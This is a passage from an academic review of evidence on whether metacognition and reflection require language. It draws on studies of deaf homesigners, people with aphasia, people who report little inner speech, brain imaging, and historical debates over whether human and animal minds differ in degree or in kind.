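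Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*, points out that the two studies' findings conflict. Morgan and Kegl found that people who passed and people who failed referred to beliefs and desires about equally often, whereas Pyers and Senghas linked success to vocabulary. Both studies found that experience of language helps, but they leave unclear what kind of experience matters.

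### Adults who invented their own gestures

Deaf people who never join a signing community usually invent gestures, known as homesign, to use with their hearing families. Homesign can have some grammatical structure, but the families do not use it among themselves. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, compared four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35 with six first-cohort signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling.

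Participants first experienced a false belief themselves. They chose a plate of four biscuits over plates with one or two, then discovered that the four were ceramic. They also matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes, then found that it contained a key. Next they watched another person, who had supposedly not seen any of this, face the same choices. They earned money for predicting what that person would pick.

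| Group | Average schooling | Predicted the biscuit mistake | Predicted the matchbox mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0.5 years | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First-cohort signers | 10.5 years | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 0.4 years | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

All the homesigners passed a similar test about a photograph. An experimenter photographed a toy duck on a chair, replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show. The homesigners knew that it would show the duck, so they could tell an outdated picture from the current state of things. Their difficulty seems to have been with beliefs. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in 35 deaf children and young people in Peru. Thirty-four passed the photograph test, but only 7 passed one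 measure of false-belief understanding and 11 passed another.

Begby doubts that such results reveal a real deficit. Homesigners get on well with family and friends, make eye contact before gesturing, and repeat or change a gesture when someone does not understand it. Begby argues that they could not do all this without grasping other points of view. The unschooled Spanish speakers also did poorly, although they were ordinary adults who talked with other people every day, so the test may measure something besides the ability to think about beliefs.

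The second objection is stronger than the first. A person who repeats a failed gesture must have noticed the failure but need not attribute a false belief to anyone, and wild chimpanzees also repeat gestures. But when half of a group of hearing adults fail a test, failing it does not prove that someone lacks the concept of belief. The Nicaraguan samples are also tiny. Even if the four homesigners had been as able as the Spanish speakers, there would have been about a one in seven chance that all of them failed the biscuit test.

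The homesigners always made the same kind of mistake. They predicted that the other person would choose the two real biscuits, or match the matchbox with the lock, as if that person knew what the homesigners knew. They had correctly predicted other people's tastes in stickers, so they understood that they had to guess what someone else would do.

Gagne and Coppola also say that the homesigners understood their own earlier belief had been false, because they switched to the plate of two biscuits once they had discovered the trick. This does not follow, since the homesigners could have changed their minds about the biscuits without thinking about their earlier belief.

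### Tests of confidence

A few studies have tested metacognition directly in deaf people, mostly by asking students how well they have understood something. In *Reading metacomprehension of Spanish deaf and hard-of-hearing students*, Rodríguez-Ortiz, Moreno-Pérez and Saldaña (2024) asked 25 deaf students, aged 13 and a half on average, to read short texts, some of which contained an invented word, as in "Suddenly, the nagaro burst". The students rated how well they had understood each text and how well they could answer a question about it. Their spoken vocabulary was typical of nine-year-olds, but their judgements were in line with their reading level.

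Earlier research was less encouraging. Rodríguez-Ortiz and colleagues report that in *Enhancing deaf students' learning from sign language and text* (2011), which used texts and lectures, deaf college students were twice as likely to overestimate their performance as to underestimate it, whereas hearing students made both errors equally often. But hearing people who read poorly also judge their own understanding less accurately, so the deaf students' overestimates may reflect difficulty with the material more than a separate weakness in metacognition.

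All these students had a language. Homesigners would be a much better test, but nobody seems to have studied their confidence or their monitoring of their own memory. Researchers could easily adapt Hampton's opt-out experiment on monkeys for them, with money as the reward, since Gagne and Coppola's participants learned a more complicated game for money with hardly any language. If homesigners declined the memory test mostly when they had forgotten the picture, this would support Proust's view that procedural metacognition does not need words. If they did not, the infant results would be harder to interpret.

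### Language, conversation, schooling and company

Growing up without a language usually means missing other things too. Lack of company does not explain the homesigners' results, because they had spent decades with relatives, friends and neighbours. Schooling does not explain them either, since the Spanish speakers had equally little. The two groups differed mainly in whether they shared a language with the people around them, but this also determined how much conversation they could have.

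In Estonia and Sweden, Meristo and others gave deaf children eight tests of understanding other minds. Native signers at bilingual schools, which taught in both sign and speech, scored 6.59 on average, about the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught only through speech scored 4.46, no better than late signers. All the native signers had learned to sign from birth, so having a language at home was not enough. Easy conversation at school may have made the difference, although the researchers did not assign children to schools at random.

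In an experiment by Wellman and Peterson, deaf children aged 5 to 13 with hearing parents spent six weeks learning about beliefs through pictures with thought bubbles. Their average score on three false-belief tests rose from 1.15 to 2.08, while untrained children hardly improved. A lack of explanations and practice seems to have held the children back more than a lack of years using language, which fits the view of Heyes and colleagues that people learn to think about minds from one another. But the lessons resembled the tests, so some children may have learned only how to answer the test questions.

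The evidence makes it likely that people normally need a shared language, and conversation about what people think, to acquire a reliable grasp of false belief. It does not prove that language is strictly necessary, because four of Morgan and Kegl's late learners passed the false-belief test, and some deaf children who fail to predict what a mistaken person will do can still explain the action afterwards in terms of that person's beliefs.

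Applying this conclusion to declarative metacognition assumes that people use the same concept of belief for themselves as for others. Carruthers accepts this assumption. If he is right, a person who cannot yet understand false beliefs in others should also be unable to judge that their own belief was false. Without this assumption, the tests do not settle whether homesigners can recognise their own mistakes. None of these studies shows that people need language to acquire procedural metacognition, and the results from infants suggest that they do not.

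## Aphasia, inner speech and brain imaging

Homesigners grew up without a full language, whereas most people with aphasia spoke normally for decades before losing much of their language to a stroke or other brain damage. Studying people with aphasia can therefore show whether adults need language at the moment they reflect.

### Thinking about beliefs after losing grammar

In 2000 the speech scientist Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported on SA, a man with severe aphasia after damage to the left side of his brain. He could barely produce or understand sentences, yet he passed tests of simple causal reasoning and of understanding false beliefs. A year later they and a colleague described a second such patient.

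Ian Apperly and colleagues described a third, PH, in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (2006). PH could no longer use sentences like "She thinks that it is a shoe". Some psychologists think children must master such sentences before they understand false beliefs, but PH made hardly any mistakes on tests about what someone falsely believes, and also passed harder tests about what one person thinks another person thinks.

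People with aphasia may express such thoughts in another way. Bánréti, Hoffmann and Vincze (2016), in *Recursive Subsystems in Aphasia and Alzheimer's Disease*, showed photographs of everyday scenes to three people with Broca's aphasia, which makes speech halting and ungrammatical, and asked what the people in them might be thinking. The patients spoke as if they were the person in the picture, much as someone might say "I'm cold!", and never answered with a sentence inside a sentence, such as "She thinks that she is cold." They evidently had some idea of what the person had in mind, but they might have reached it by imagining themselves in the scene, without recognising it as somebody's thought.

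Grammar also seems unnecessary for keeping track of how a problem is structured. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men could not use word order to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but they could do subtractions, where order also matters, and sums with brackets. So they could handle the kind of structure that Bermúdez thinks only sentences reveal. He could accept this result, though, because a written equation displays its parts much as a sentence does.

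In *Global aphasia and the language of thought* (2020), the philosopher Fred Adams argues that research on global aphasia, in which people lose most of their ability both to speak and to understand, supports Fodor's theory that we think in Mentalese. The research suggests that these patients think in something other than English, but that could be Mentalese, images, maps or some format that nobody has described.

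#### Patients who do worse

Other patients with aphasia reason poorly. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* reports on 14 people with a disease that gradually destroys grammar and fluent speech. They watched silent videos and judged whether each ending fit what the character falsely believed. They were less accurate than healthy people. Their ability to repeat simple and complex sentences best predicted their scores, followed by their performance on a test of mental control.

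*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* found a similar link after strokes. Patients with poor comprehension did worse on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people use feedback to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. Patients who could repeat sentences well but understood little also reasoned badly, so the problem was not just difficulty holding words in mind.

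Language and reasoning often decline together in these findings, which could be because reasoning uses language or because the same injury damages both. A progressive disease spreads through neighbouring tissue, and bigger strokes tend to harm more abilities. One patient who reasons well without grammar is better evidence on whether reasoning needs language than many who have lost both, because nearby damage cannot explain a preserved ability. This argument requires only that some patients keep the ability to reason, and *Keynote presentation* (2023), a summary of research on global aphasia, reports that calculation and reasoning about other minds survive in "some people" with the condition.

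However, the patients who passed still had some words, and the tests mostly concerned other people's beliefs. Like the results from deaf late learners, these results may therefore not apply to people's own beliefs.

### Judging one's own answers without inner speech

Langland-Hassan, Gauker and colleagues (2017) tested self-judgement directly in *Metacognitive deficits in categorization tasks in a population with impaired inner speech*, using a task modelled on the opt-out experiments with animals. They recruited 13 stroke survivors, most of whom spoke poorly but understood fairly well. They excluded three who had trouble understanding and one whose language was nearly normal, and compared the remaining nine with 11 healthy people of similar age and education.

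The researchers first checked whether the patients could use words silently. Participants saw 40 pairs of pictures and indicated, without speaking, whether the names rhymed, as "box" and "socks" do. The healthy group averaged 37.2 correct answers. The patients averaged 20.8, close to the 20 expected from guessing.

In the main task, each trial went as follows:

1. The participant saw five pictures and chose the four that belonged together.
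2. They touched a smiling, neutral or frowning face to show how confident they were.
3. They could take one token and move on, or continue.
4. If they continued, they had to pick a new picture that belonged with their four. They won three tokens if they were right and lost three if they were wrong.

On some trials the four pictures looked alike, such as four large green circles beside a small one. On others they came from one setting, such as a picnic. On the "categorial" trials they shared something more abstract, such as being living things (a tree, an elephant, a fish and a bird, but not a vase).

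The patients sorted all three kinds of picture about as well as the healthy group, and judged their own sorting about as well when the pictures looked alike or came from one setting. On the categorial trials, though, their confidence matched their accuracy only 70% of the time, compared with 88% for the healthy group. The percentages were the same for their decisions to continue or stop.

Langland-Hassan and colleagues suggest that hearing a phrase such as "living beings" in one's head is a sign that one has found the right answer. On the other trials, a mental picture of a circle or a picnic could serve as the same kind of sign, but the categorial trials have no obvious substitute for the words. If this is right, inner speech is one useful cue among several.

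#### Lost speech or nearby damage?

Six of the nine patients had Broca's aphasia, which usually follows damage to the left frontal lobe, close to areas that seem to support confidence judgements, so the deficit might come from damage to those areas. The researchers' best answer is that the patients judged their own performance normally on two of the three kinds of trial. General damage to metacognition should also have affected their judgements on the shape trials, which were about as difficult as the categorial ones.

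Their other answer is weaker. Seven of the nine patients scored in the normal range on nonverbal tests of attention, planning and spatial skill, and none of these scores correlated significantly with self-judgement on the categorial trials. But with only nine people, a correlation would have to be about 0.67 to reach significance. The study also did not compare patients by the location of their brain damage.

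A person who chose the smiling face every time would get a self-knowledge score equal to their sorting accuracy, so a slight difference in sorting could look like a difference in self-knowledge. The two groups sorted almost equally well, though, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

It is also unclear what the rhyming test measures. Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues (2015), in *Inner speech deficits in people with aphasia*, found that patients who could name objects aloud and recognise rhymes they heard were still severely impaired at silent rhyming. Yet in *Inner speech in the daily lives of people with aphasia*, a pilot study, most participants said they used inner speech often, though one of the others said he saw words in his head as if on a teleprompter. Someone who fails the rhyming test may therefore still have inner speech but be unable to hold the sounds of two words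 in mind and compare them.

In a follow-up, *Assessing Abstract Thought and its Relation to Language*, Langland-Hassan, Faries and colleagues devised picture problems that varied in how abstract they were. People with aphasia were less accurate than the comparison group, and their answers slowed more as the problems became more abstract. Those who spoke less well also took longer to report their confidence. This fits the idea that words help with abstract judgements, but slower answers don't show that people can't make such judgements without words.

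Peter Langland-Hassan, the philosopher who led this research, argues in *Inner Speech and Metacognition* that existing theories require a single episode of inner speech to carry both the sound of the words and their full meaning, and that nobody has shown how it could. He concludes that if inner speech is especially valuable for metacognition, "we do not currently understand why it is".

### People who report little or no inner voice

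Some healthy adults say they rarely or never talk to themselves silently. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) named this anendophasia in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*. They gave four tasks to 47 people with high scores for inner speech and 46 with low scores, recruited from 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire about how they think.

| Task | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
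| Recalling five dissimilar words in order | 4.19 words | 3.69 words |
| Recalling five similar-sounding words in order | 3.43 words | 3.02 words |
| Recognising that the names of two pictures rhyme (similar spelling) | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Recognising that the names of two pictures rhyme (different spelling) | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Alternating between adding and subtracting, with no reminder | 94.6% | 93.2% |
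| Judging whether two animal silhouettes are the same | 95.6% | 95.5% |

The participants with less inner speech did worse at remembering words and recognising rhymes, but not significantly worse at the other two tasks. The gap in memory and rhyming disappeared among people who said they had talked aloud during those tasks. Both groups were slower to tell apart two pictures of dogs than a dog and a cat, so having less inner speech did not change how categories affected what they saw.

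The results for switching between adding and subtracting are the most relevant to metacognition, because the task requires people to keep track of what they have just done. Earlier experiments suggested that inner speech helps with this. Johanne Nedergaard said that some participants used other methods, such as tapping with a different finger for each type of sum (University of Copenhagen, 2024).

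None of the tasks measured metacognition, so the study does not show whether people with little inner speech are worse at judging their own answers. But every participant had answered questions about how they think. A person who truthfully reports "I don't think in words" has made a declarative metacognitive judgement, though reporting it requires language.

#### The replies

In *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?* (2025), Lind accepts the differences in performance that Nedergaard and Lupyan reported as an original finding but disputes their main conclusion. Lind argues that they had no compelling evidence that anyone completely lacks inner speech. The objection is fair, since Nedergaard and Lupyan acknowledge that many people in their low-scoring group reported some inner speech, and that their measurements cannot distinguish people who produce less inner speech from people who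 are less aware of producing it.

Russell Hurlburt joined the debate in 2026 with *Fidelity Versus Validity Using Anendophasia as an Example*. Both sides had cited his interviews, in which people describe what was in their mind when a beeper went off at a random moment. Hurlburt replied that these interviews aim to describe experience faithfully, and that anendophasia is an experience, not a theoretical construct. On this view, a memory test cannot settle whether someone lacks an inner voice.

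The dispute leaves the evidence on reflection weak. Bermúdez is wrong if some people have no inner speech but can still consciously think about their own thoughts, unless they do it by imagining written sentences. To test this, researchers first have to find such people, and then give them a task closer to reflection than rhyming.

### Keeping the inner voice busy

Researchers can also interfere with inner speech in healthy adults by asking them to repeat a few syllables aloud (articulatory suppression). Bastian, Lerique and colleagues (2017), in *Language facilitates introspection*, used this technique to study how people notice that their mind has wandered. Noticing this is close to declarative metacognition, since the person has to recognise that they were thinking about something else.

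Students watched digits on a screen and pressed a key for every digit except 3. They did this task by itself, while repeating "a-b-c" aloud, or while tapping a foot to the same beat. They pressed another key whenever they caught themselves daydreaming, and the computer sometimes interrupted to ask whether they were on task.

The 25 students in the analysis caught themselves daydreaming an average of 1.96 times while repeating "a-b-c", compared with 3.04 times with no second task and 3.00 times while tapping. They did not daydream significantly less often. When interrupted, they were off task 34% of the time while repeating the letters, 38% with no second task and 40% while tapping. So the fall in noticing was larger than any fall in daydreaming. The thoughts that students caught by themselves were also more often verbal than those found by interrupting them (36% against 18%).

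In a second experiment, people were more aware of their daydreams when the task showed them more words and fewer pictures. In a third, which used a smartphone app, people reported being more aware of daydreams with more vivid inner speech. Together, the three experiments are good evidence that inner speech helps people notice their thoughts. But the students still caught themselves daydreaming about two thirds as often while repeating letters as they did otherwise, so occupying the inner voice reduced noticing without preventing it. Repeating "a-b-c" also probably leaves much of a person's language ability free.

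A second task can impair metacognition even if it isn't specifically verbal. In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2015), people made visual judgements while doing a memory task. When they had to rearrange what they were remembering rather than just hold it in memory, their confidence became a poorer guide to their accuracy, but their visual judgements were just as accurate. Second tasks may therefore interfere with confidence by competing for working memory rather than language.

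Research on mindreading has had the same problem. In 2007 Ashley Newton and Jill de Villiers found that adults failed a silent false-belief test while repeating speech as they heard it, but passed while tapping a rhythm. James Dungan and Rebecca Saxe later used a tapping task that strained spatial memory as much as the speech task did. People succeeded equally often during both, which suggests that the earlier speech task had simply been more demanding than the tapping.

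*Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a 2026 review, found that what people repeat, how they say it and how fast all differ widely between laboratories, and that these differences probably affect how much the tasks disrupt inner speech. A single failure to find interference is therefore weak evidence that inner speech plays no role.

### What brain scans show

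#### The language network

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (2024) that adults do not need language for most kinds of thinking. Their evidence comes partly from people with aphasia and partly from brain scans.

Researchers first scan a volunteer reading sentences and lists of nonsense words. Comparing the two reveals the areas of that person's brain that respond to meaning and grammar, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. The researchers then measure activity in those same areas while the volunteer does other tasks. The areas respond strongly to language, whether read or heard, but hardly at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles, demanding memory tasks or reasoning about other people's beliefs.

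Locating the network separately in each person matters because its position varies. In 2012 Fedorenko and colleagues showed that Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, contains patches that respond to language right beside patches that respond to difficult tasks of many kinds. Averaging many brains blurs the two, so language areas can seem to contribute to reasoning when the activity comes from neighbouring areas. A stroke can easily damage both, which makes the poor reasoning of some patients with aphasia harder to interpret.

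Low activity in the language network does not prove that it contributes nothing, since a scanner could miss a brief silent "no, that's wrong". But people with aphasia can do several of the same tasks despite severe damage to the network, which makes a large hidden contribution unlikely. These tasks involve reasoning about numbers, objects and other people, however, so they provide little evidence about how people judge their own thoughts.

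#### Confidence and the prefrontal cortex

Brain scans link judging one's own performance to different areas. In 2010 Stephen Fleming, one of the researchers behind the cultural origins hypothesis, and his colleagues gave 32 people a difficult visual task and asked how confident they were in each answer. Those whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely had more grey matter in the anterior prefrontal cortex, just behind the forehead.

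In a 2014 study by Fleming and others, people with injuries to this area were worse at judging their accuracy on a visual task, although they did the task normally. Their judgements about their memory were unimpaired. These findings match the effects of prefrontal inactivation in monkeys, and they suggest that self-knowledge does not depend on a single part of the brain.

Anthony Vaccaro and Fleming combined 47 brain imaging studies in 2018. Judging one's own performance was associated with activity in the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the insula and the precuneus, a region towards the back of the brain. Some of the prefrontal activity overlapped with areas people use to think about other minds. Carruthers would expect this overlap, but neighbouring groups of cells with different functions can look like one area in a combined analysis.

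These areas are largely separate from the language network, as we would expect if adults can judge their confidence without words. The match with monkeys also suggests that part of this system evolved before speech. But in most of these studies, people rate a perception or a memory on a scale, which may need little more than procedural metacognition. The studies are weaker evidence about judgements such as "I believed that because I wanted it to be true."

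### Built by language, then independent of it

Someone who thinks that language produces reflection can accept most of this evidence and reply that every adult in these studies grew up speaking. Varley's patients may have learned to think about beliefs through years of conversation, and kept the ability after aphasia impaired their language. Vygotsky's theory allows for something similar, since he argued that talking with others develops into a way of thinking.

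The objection is good, and we can test it by comparing adults who never learned a full language with adults who learned one and lost it. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for a test of declarative metacognition that does not require words.

| Hypothesis | Adults who never learned a full language | Adults who learned one and lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Language is not necessary | Can succeed | Can succeed |
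| People need language to acquire the ability but not to use it | Fail | Can succeed |
| People need language each time they use the ability | Fail | Fail |

The evidence so far on understanding other people's false beliefs comes closest to the middle row, since the homesigners in Nicaragua failed and SA and PH passed. Siegal (2001) had already noted part of this contrast in *Mind over grammar*: adults with aphasia can reason about minds without explicit knowledge of grammar, whereas deaf children can have that knowledge and still do badly. But the deaf adults and the patients with aphasia took different tests, and hearing adults with little schooling also found the homesigners' test hard.

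Nobody seems to have made the comparison for people's own beliefs. A study could adapt Gagne and Coppola's trick with ceramic biscuits. After discovering the trick, each person would choose between pictures to show what they had first thought the biscuits were. Homesigners and people with global aphasia could take this test and a betting task that measures procedural metacognition. If the homesigners bet sensibly but could not identify their earlier belief, while some of the patients could do both, this would be strong evidence that people need language to acquire declarative metacognition but not to use it. Testing the homesigners again after they had learned a sign language would show whether language made the difference.

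Brain scans could also test whether language builds metacognition and is then no longer needed for it. Researchers could locate each volunteer's language network, then scan it while the volunteer rates their confidence and recalls what they used to believe. If the idea is right, the network should be active when young children first learn to make such judgements, and much less active in adults.

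## Difference of degree or of kind: the evolutionary comparison

Even if people need language to learn to judge their own beliefs, humans and other animals may not differ in kind. Language might only strengthen an ability that apes have in a weaker form. Whether they do differ in kind depends partly on what the phrase means, and writers have used it in several senses.

### What makes a difference one of kind

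A difference of kind can mean that one species has a mechanism another lacks. Most bats find insects by listening for the echoes of their own calls, and cats have nothing comparable. A new system of inheritance would also count, for example if humans pass on ways of thinking by teaching as well as through their genes. Other writers mean a threshold, where a small change in one thing has a large effect on another, as when water freezes after cooling by a single degree.

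Sometimes a gap between living species exists only because the species that would have filled it have died out. Neanderthals and *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, were both alive some 60,000 years ago. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf points out that the gap between human and nonhuman minds would have been much smaller then.

Suddendorf was replying to *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008), the main modern attack on Darwin's view, which appeared with comments from more than twenty researchers and teams. Another commenter, Gordon Burghardt, recalled the philosopher Mortimer Adler's 1968 list of kinds of difference. Adler called a difference "apparent" if missing intermediates explain it, "superficial" if a threshold does, and "radical" only if one side has a wholly new factor. He thought that humans differ radically from animals because they have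 a nonmaterial power of conceptual thought.

Hardly anyone in this dispute defends a radical difference in Adler's sense. The question is usually whether evolution produced a new mechanism, which can happen in small steps. The ancestors of bats, for example, already called and heard, and gradual improvements in both could have led to finding prey by echo.

### How gradual change can look like a jump

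A large difference in performance does not prove a new mechanism. Suppose an animal gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the attempt. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. The table compares a short task with a long one.

| Chance of getting each step right | Completes a task of 2 steps | Completes a task of 20 steps |
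|---|---|---|
| 79% | 62% | 1% |
| 84% | 71% | 3% |
| 89% | 79% | 10% |
| 94% | 88% | 29% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% |

Reliability rises by five percentage points from each row to the next. Success on the short task rises almost evenly, but success on the long task hardly changes at first and then rises steeply. Suppose the species in the 89% and 94% rows died out. A psychologist who gave the long task to the species on either side of them would find success rates of 3% and 82%, and might conclude that one species had an ability the other lacked, even though both do the task in the same way and one just makes fewer slips.

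Judging one's own past belief could be a long task in this sense, since a person has to recall what they believed, keep it separate from what they know now, and compare the two. Nobody has shown that reflection arose this way. But to establish a new mechanism, we need different evidence, such as a different pattern of mistakes.

### Darwin, Müller, Mivart and Romanes

Darwin conceded in *The Descent of Man* that the mental gap between humans and apes was immense, but argued that the gap between a lamprey and an ape was wider still and was filled by countless intermediate species. This shows that a very large mental difference can arise through small steps, though not that the difference between humans and apes did.

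Darwin also gave language a larger role than you might expect from his claim that human and animal minds differ in degree, not kind. He thought that nobody could follow a long train of thought without words, spoken or silent, just as nobody could do a long calculation without figures. He doubted that self-consciousness was peculiar to humans, but suggested that if it was, it might be a by-product of other advanced abilities that had developed mainly through the use of language. So someone can accept Darwin's view of evolution and still hold that people can reflect because they have language.

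Friedrich Max Müller, a German-born scholar of languages at Oxford, thought that language disproved such continuity. "Language is our Rubicon, and no brute will dare to cross it," he told an audience in 1861. He held that thought and language are inseparable. By comparing related languages, he traced their words back to a few hundred roots, which seemed to express general ideas, such as digging or shining. Animal cries express no general ideas, so he concluded that words could not have grown out of them.

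The roots cannot support this conclusion because they are what survived from a long history of speech, not the first words anyone spoke. Comparing languages takes us back only several thousand years, and people had been talking for far longer than that.

The zoologist St. George Mivart accepted that the human body had evolved but denied that reason had. Mivart (1889), in *The Origin of Human Reason*, argued roughly as follows:

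1. A real difference of kind does not admit of more or less. A thing either has a certain nature or does not.
2. Whatever evolves gradually passes through more and less.
3. So a real difference of kind "cannot be evolved".
4. Human reason differs in kind from anything in animals, since an animal that had it would soon make this plain by signs, and none does.

Mivart held that a sign had to be intentional, a device for letting someone else know what ideas one has combined, and he thought that animals make no such signs. He cited the start of life and the start of feeling to show that nature contains sharp breaks, and he thought Pasteur's experiments confirmed the first. He allowed that such a break might look smooth to us, just as the hour hand of a clock may seem to glide when it moves in tiny jerks.

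If a difference of kind by definition cannot develop gradually, we still need to establish whether reason differs from animal thought in that way. Mivart's only evidence that it does is that animals make no signs, and even the present difference in signs would not show how it arose. His example of life also looks weaker now. Pasteur showed that microbes do not arise in sterile broth, but that is little evidence about what chemistry could do on the early Earth over millions of years.

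Mivart was answering *Mental Evolution in Man* (1888) by George Romanes, a younger friend of Darwin's. Romanes began with general reasons to expect continuity. He argued that evolution had been continuous everywhere else, and that every child passes from no reflection to adult reflection without a visible leap. He also thought that children acquire abilities in much the same order as those abilities appear across the animal kingdom, and that the human species had itself gone on developing.

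The most relevant argument is that children come to reflect by small steps, which shows that gradual change can produce the difference. But children have human brains and grow up among people who already speak, whereas the first speakers had no one to learn language from.

Romanes then tried to show how the change could have happened by distinguishing stages of naming. A parrot or a baby can attach a sound to one thing by habit. It may then extend the name to similar-looking things, as when a child who has learned "star" uses it for candles. Neither needs to think of the word as a name to do this. Later, a person names a thing knowing that they are naming it, and can then combine names to assert that something is true.

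On this account, a toddler who says that her sister is crying states a fact without thinking of it as a fact. Toddlers talk about what they and other people feel and do, often referring to themselves by name, and only gradually begin to talk about their own thoughts. So Romanes agreed with Müller that full self-consciousness goes with language, but thought that simpler naming came before both.

Romanes explained the intermediate stages better than Müller or Mivart did. His account is weakest at the last step, when the child begins to know that it is naming things. He could show that this happens gradually, but not why a child who can already name things should start to think about naming. Much of his evidence about animals was also anecdotal.

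The two men disagreed much less about feeling. Mivart thought it beyond dispute that the higher animals feel. Romanes credited animals with 23 emotions, including shame, revenge and a sense of the ludicrous, and left out only the human emotions connected with religion, morality and the sublime.

Darwin and Mivart shared an assumption that later writers have mostly given up. *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate* attributes to Darwin the claim that if human and animal minds are discontinuous, then the human mind did not evolve by natural selection. Mivart accepted this claim but drew the opposite conclusion from it. But a gap between living species can result from thresholds, extinction or culture, so people can accept both the gap and evolution.

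### Thinking about relations between relations

Penn and colleagues argue that human and animal minds differ in both degree and kind. In their view, many animals learn about relations they can perceive, such as that two pictures look alike, but only humans think about relations between relations. Preschool children, for example, can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its kennel, although birds do not look like dogs and nests do not look like kennels.

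Baboons and pigeons can learn to report whether the icons on a screen are the same or different, but they may be responding only to how varied the display is, without grasping a relation between the icons. Psychologists measure this variety as entropy, −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of icons of type *i*. Identical icons have an entropy of 0 however many there are, while sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 and two different icons have an entropy of only 1. An animal that relies on variety should therefore start to fail with small displays, mainly when the icons differ.

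Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in two baboons, which learned to match a display of 16 icons to another that showed the same relation. When the sample display had only two icons, the baboons still succeeded if the icons were identical but performed at chance if they differed. The change hardly affected two people who took the same test. This is better evidence of a different mechanism than a low score would be, because the theory predicts which trials the baboons would get wrong. The study tested only two baboons, though, and Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming replied that some rhesus monkeys had judged pairs as well as larger displays. Those monkeys still failed, over thousands of trials, to match one relation with another.

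The best candidate for an animal that can reason by analogy is Sarah, the chimpanzee who peeked into Premack's containers. She once judged that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a can opener. Nobody has repeated the result. In later tests with geometric shapes, Sarah seemed to count how many features changed, treating a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling.

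#### What language adds

Penn and colleagues do not think that language alone explains the gap. They cite SA, who reasoned well without grammar, and deaf children who invent gestures with some grammatical structure. Decades of symbol training have not given any animal a human grammar or, in their view, made it better at relational reasoning. They also find it hard to see how nested sentences could help a creature with no nested thoughts to express. They suspect that language and relational thinking evolved together.

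Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie replied that symbols matter more than this. In one experiment, four chimpanzees with some symbol training learned to match relations, while a fifth without it failed. Three-year-olds also did much better at such a task if they heard a word for the relation, such as "double", or even an invented word. The evidence from children is stronger, because one untrained chimpanzee is a poor comparison group, and three orangutans and a gorilla have passed a similar test without symbols. Gentner and Christie conclude that the difference between humans and apes is graded at first and becomes large as people learn a language and a culture.

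The linguist Derek Bickerton complained that relational thinking only renames what it is meant to explain, as when Molière's doctor says that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power. Bermúdez made a similar objection. Bickerton's own explanation was that words gave people units to think with. Without them, he thought, an animal might store how a leopard looks, sounds and smells in separate places, with nothing to connect them and no way to think about leopards when none is near. But scrub-jays remember which food they hid, where and when, so some animals seem to keep track of absent things.

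Several critics thought the comparisons were unfair. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton pointed out that people usually receive instructions in words, and Allen Gardner noted that researchers often compare caged chimpanzees with children from comfortable homes. In response, Penn and colleagues proposed tests that require no words. Michael Tetzlaff and Carruthers doubted that a single ability explains all the differences, since working out what someone believes does not seem to involve relations between relations.

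#### A gap between living species

Edward Wasserman asked how minds could differ in kind if, as the article by Penn and colleagues also says, they differ in the degree to which they approximate a system of symbols. Penn and colleagues had partly answered this in a note, where they accept that all biological differences are ultimately matters of degree. By a discontinuity they mean a large gap between the abilities of humans and those of every other living species. This claim is about species alive today, and Darwin could have accepted much of it.

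They did not analyse metacognition, though they expected their theory to cover it. If it does, animals could still have procedural metacognition, but they might be unable to think "I thought the food was in the box, but I was wrong", because that thought relates a belief to a fact. The main recent challenge to the theory is the 2025 experiment in which chimpanzees gave up a choice once the reason for it was undermined, although they may have done so without thinking about how one piece of evidence affects another.

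### Several dimensions in place of one ladder

Talk of degree suggests a single scale with humans at the top. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, reject this picture for conscious experience. They think that it barely makes sense to ask whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. They propose five dimensions instead:

- how rich an animal's perception is;
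- how rich its pleasures, pains and other evaluations are;
- how unified its experience is at a single moment;
- how far its experience hangs together over time;
- how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world outside.

An animal can rank high on one dimension of experience and low on another. A dog probably has a richer world of smells than any person, though it may connect its past and future much less than a person does. An octopus has most of its nerve cells in its arms, so its experience might be less unified than ours, even if its sight or touch is rich.

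Veit's *The Explanandum* (2023) adopts the framework and argues that researchers could in principle measure each dimension separately. Some dimensions are easier to measure than others. Experiments can show how finely a crow distinguishes colours, but there is no agreed test of how unified its experience is.

The framework suggests that animals without much self-awareness may still have rich experiences, contrary to what we would expect if we ranked species on a single scale. But it does not settle whether a difference is one of kind, because a species might lack one dimension entirely. And since the dimensions describe experience, we cannot tell from an animal's place on them whether it can judge its own beliefs.

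### Could culture make the break?

Dewart called speech a new form of heredity. This idea does not depend on the rest of his theory. A simple calculation shows how teaching could create a sharp difference between species without a sharp difference in their genes.

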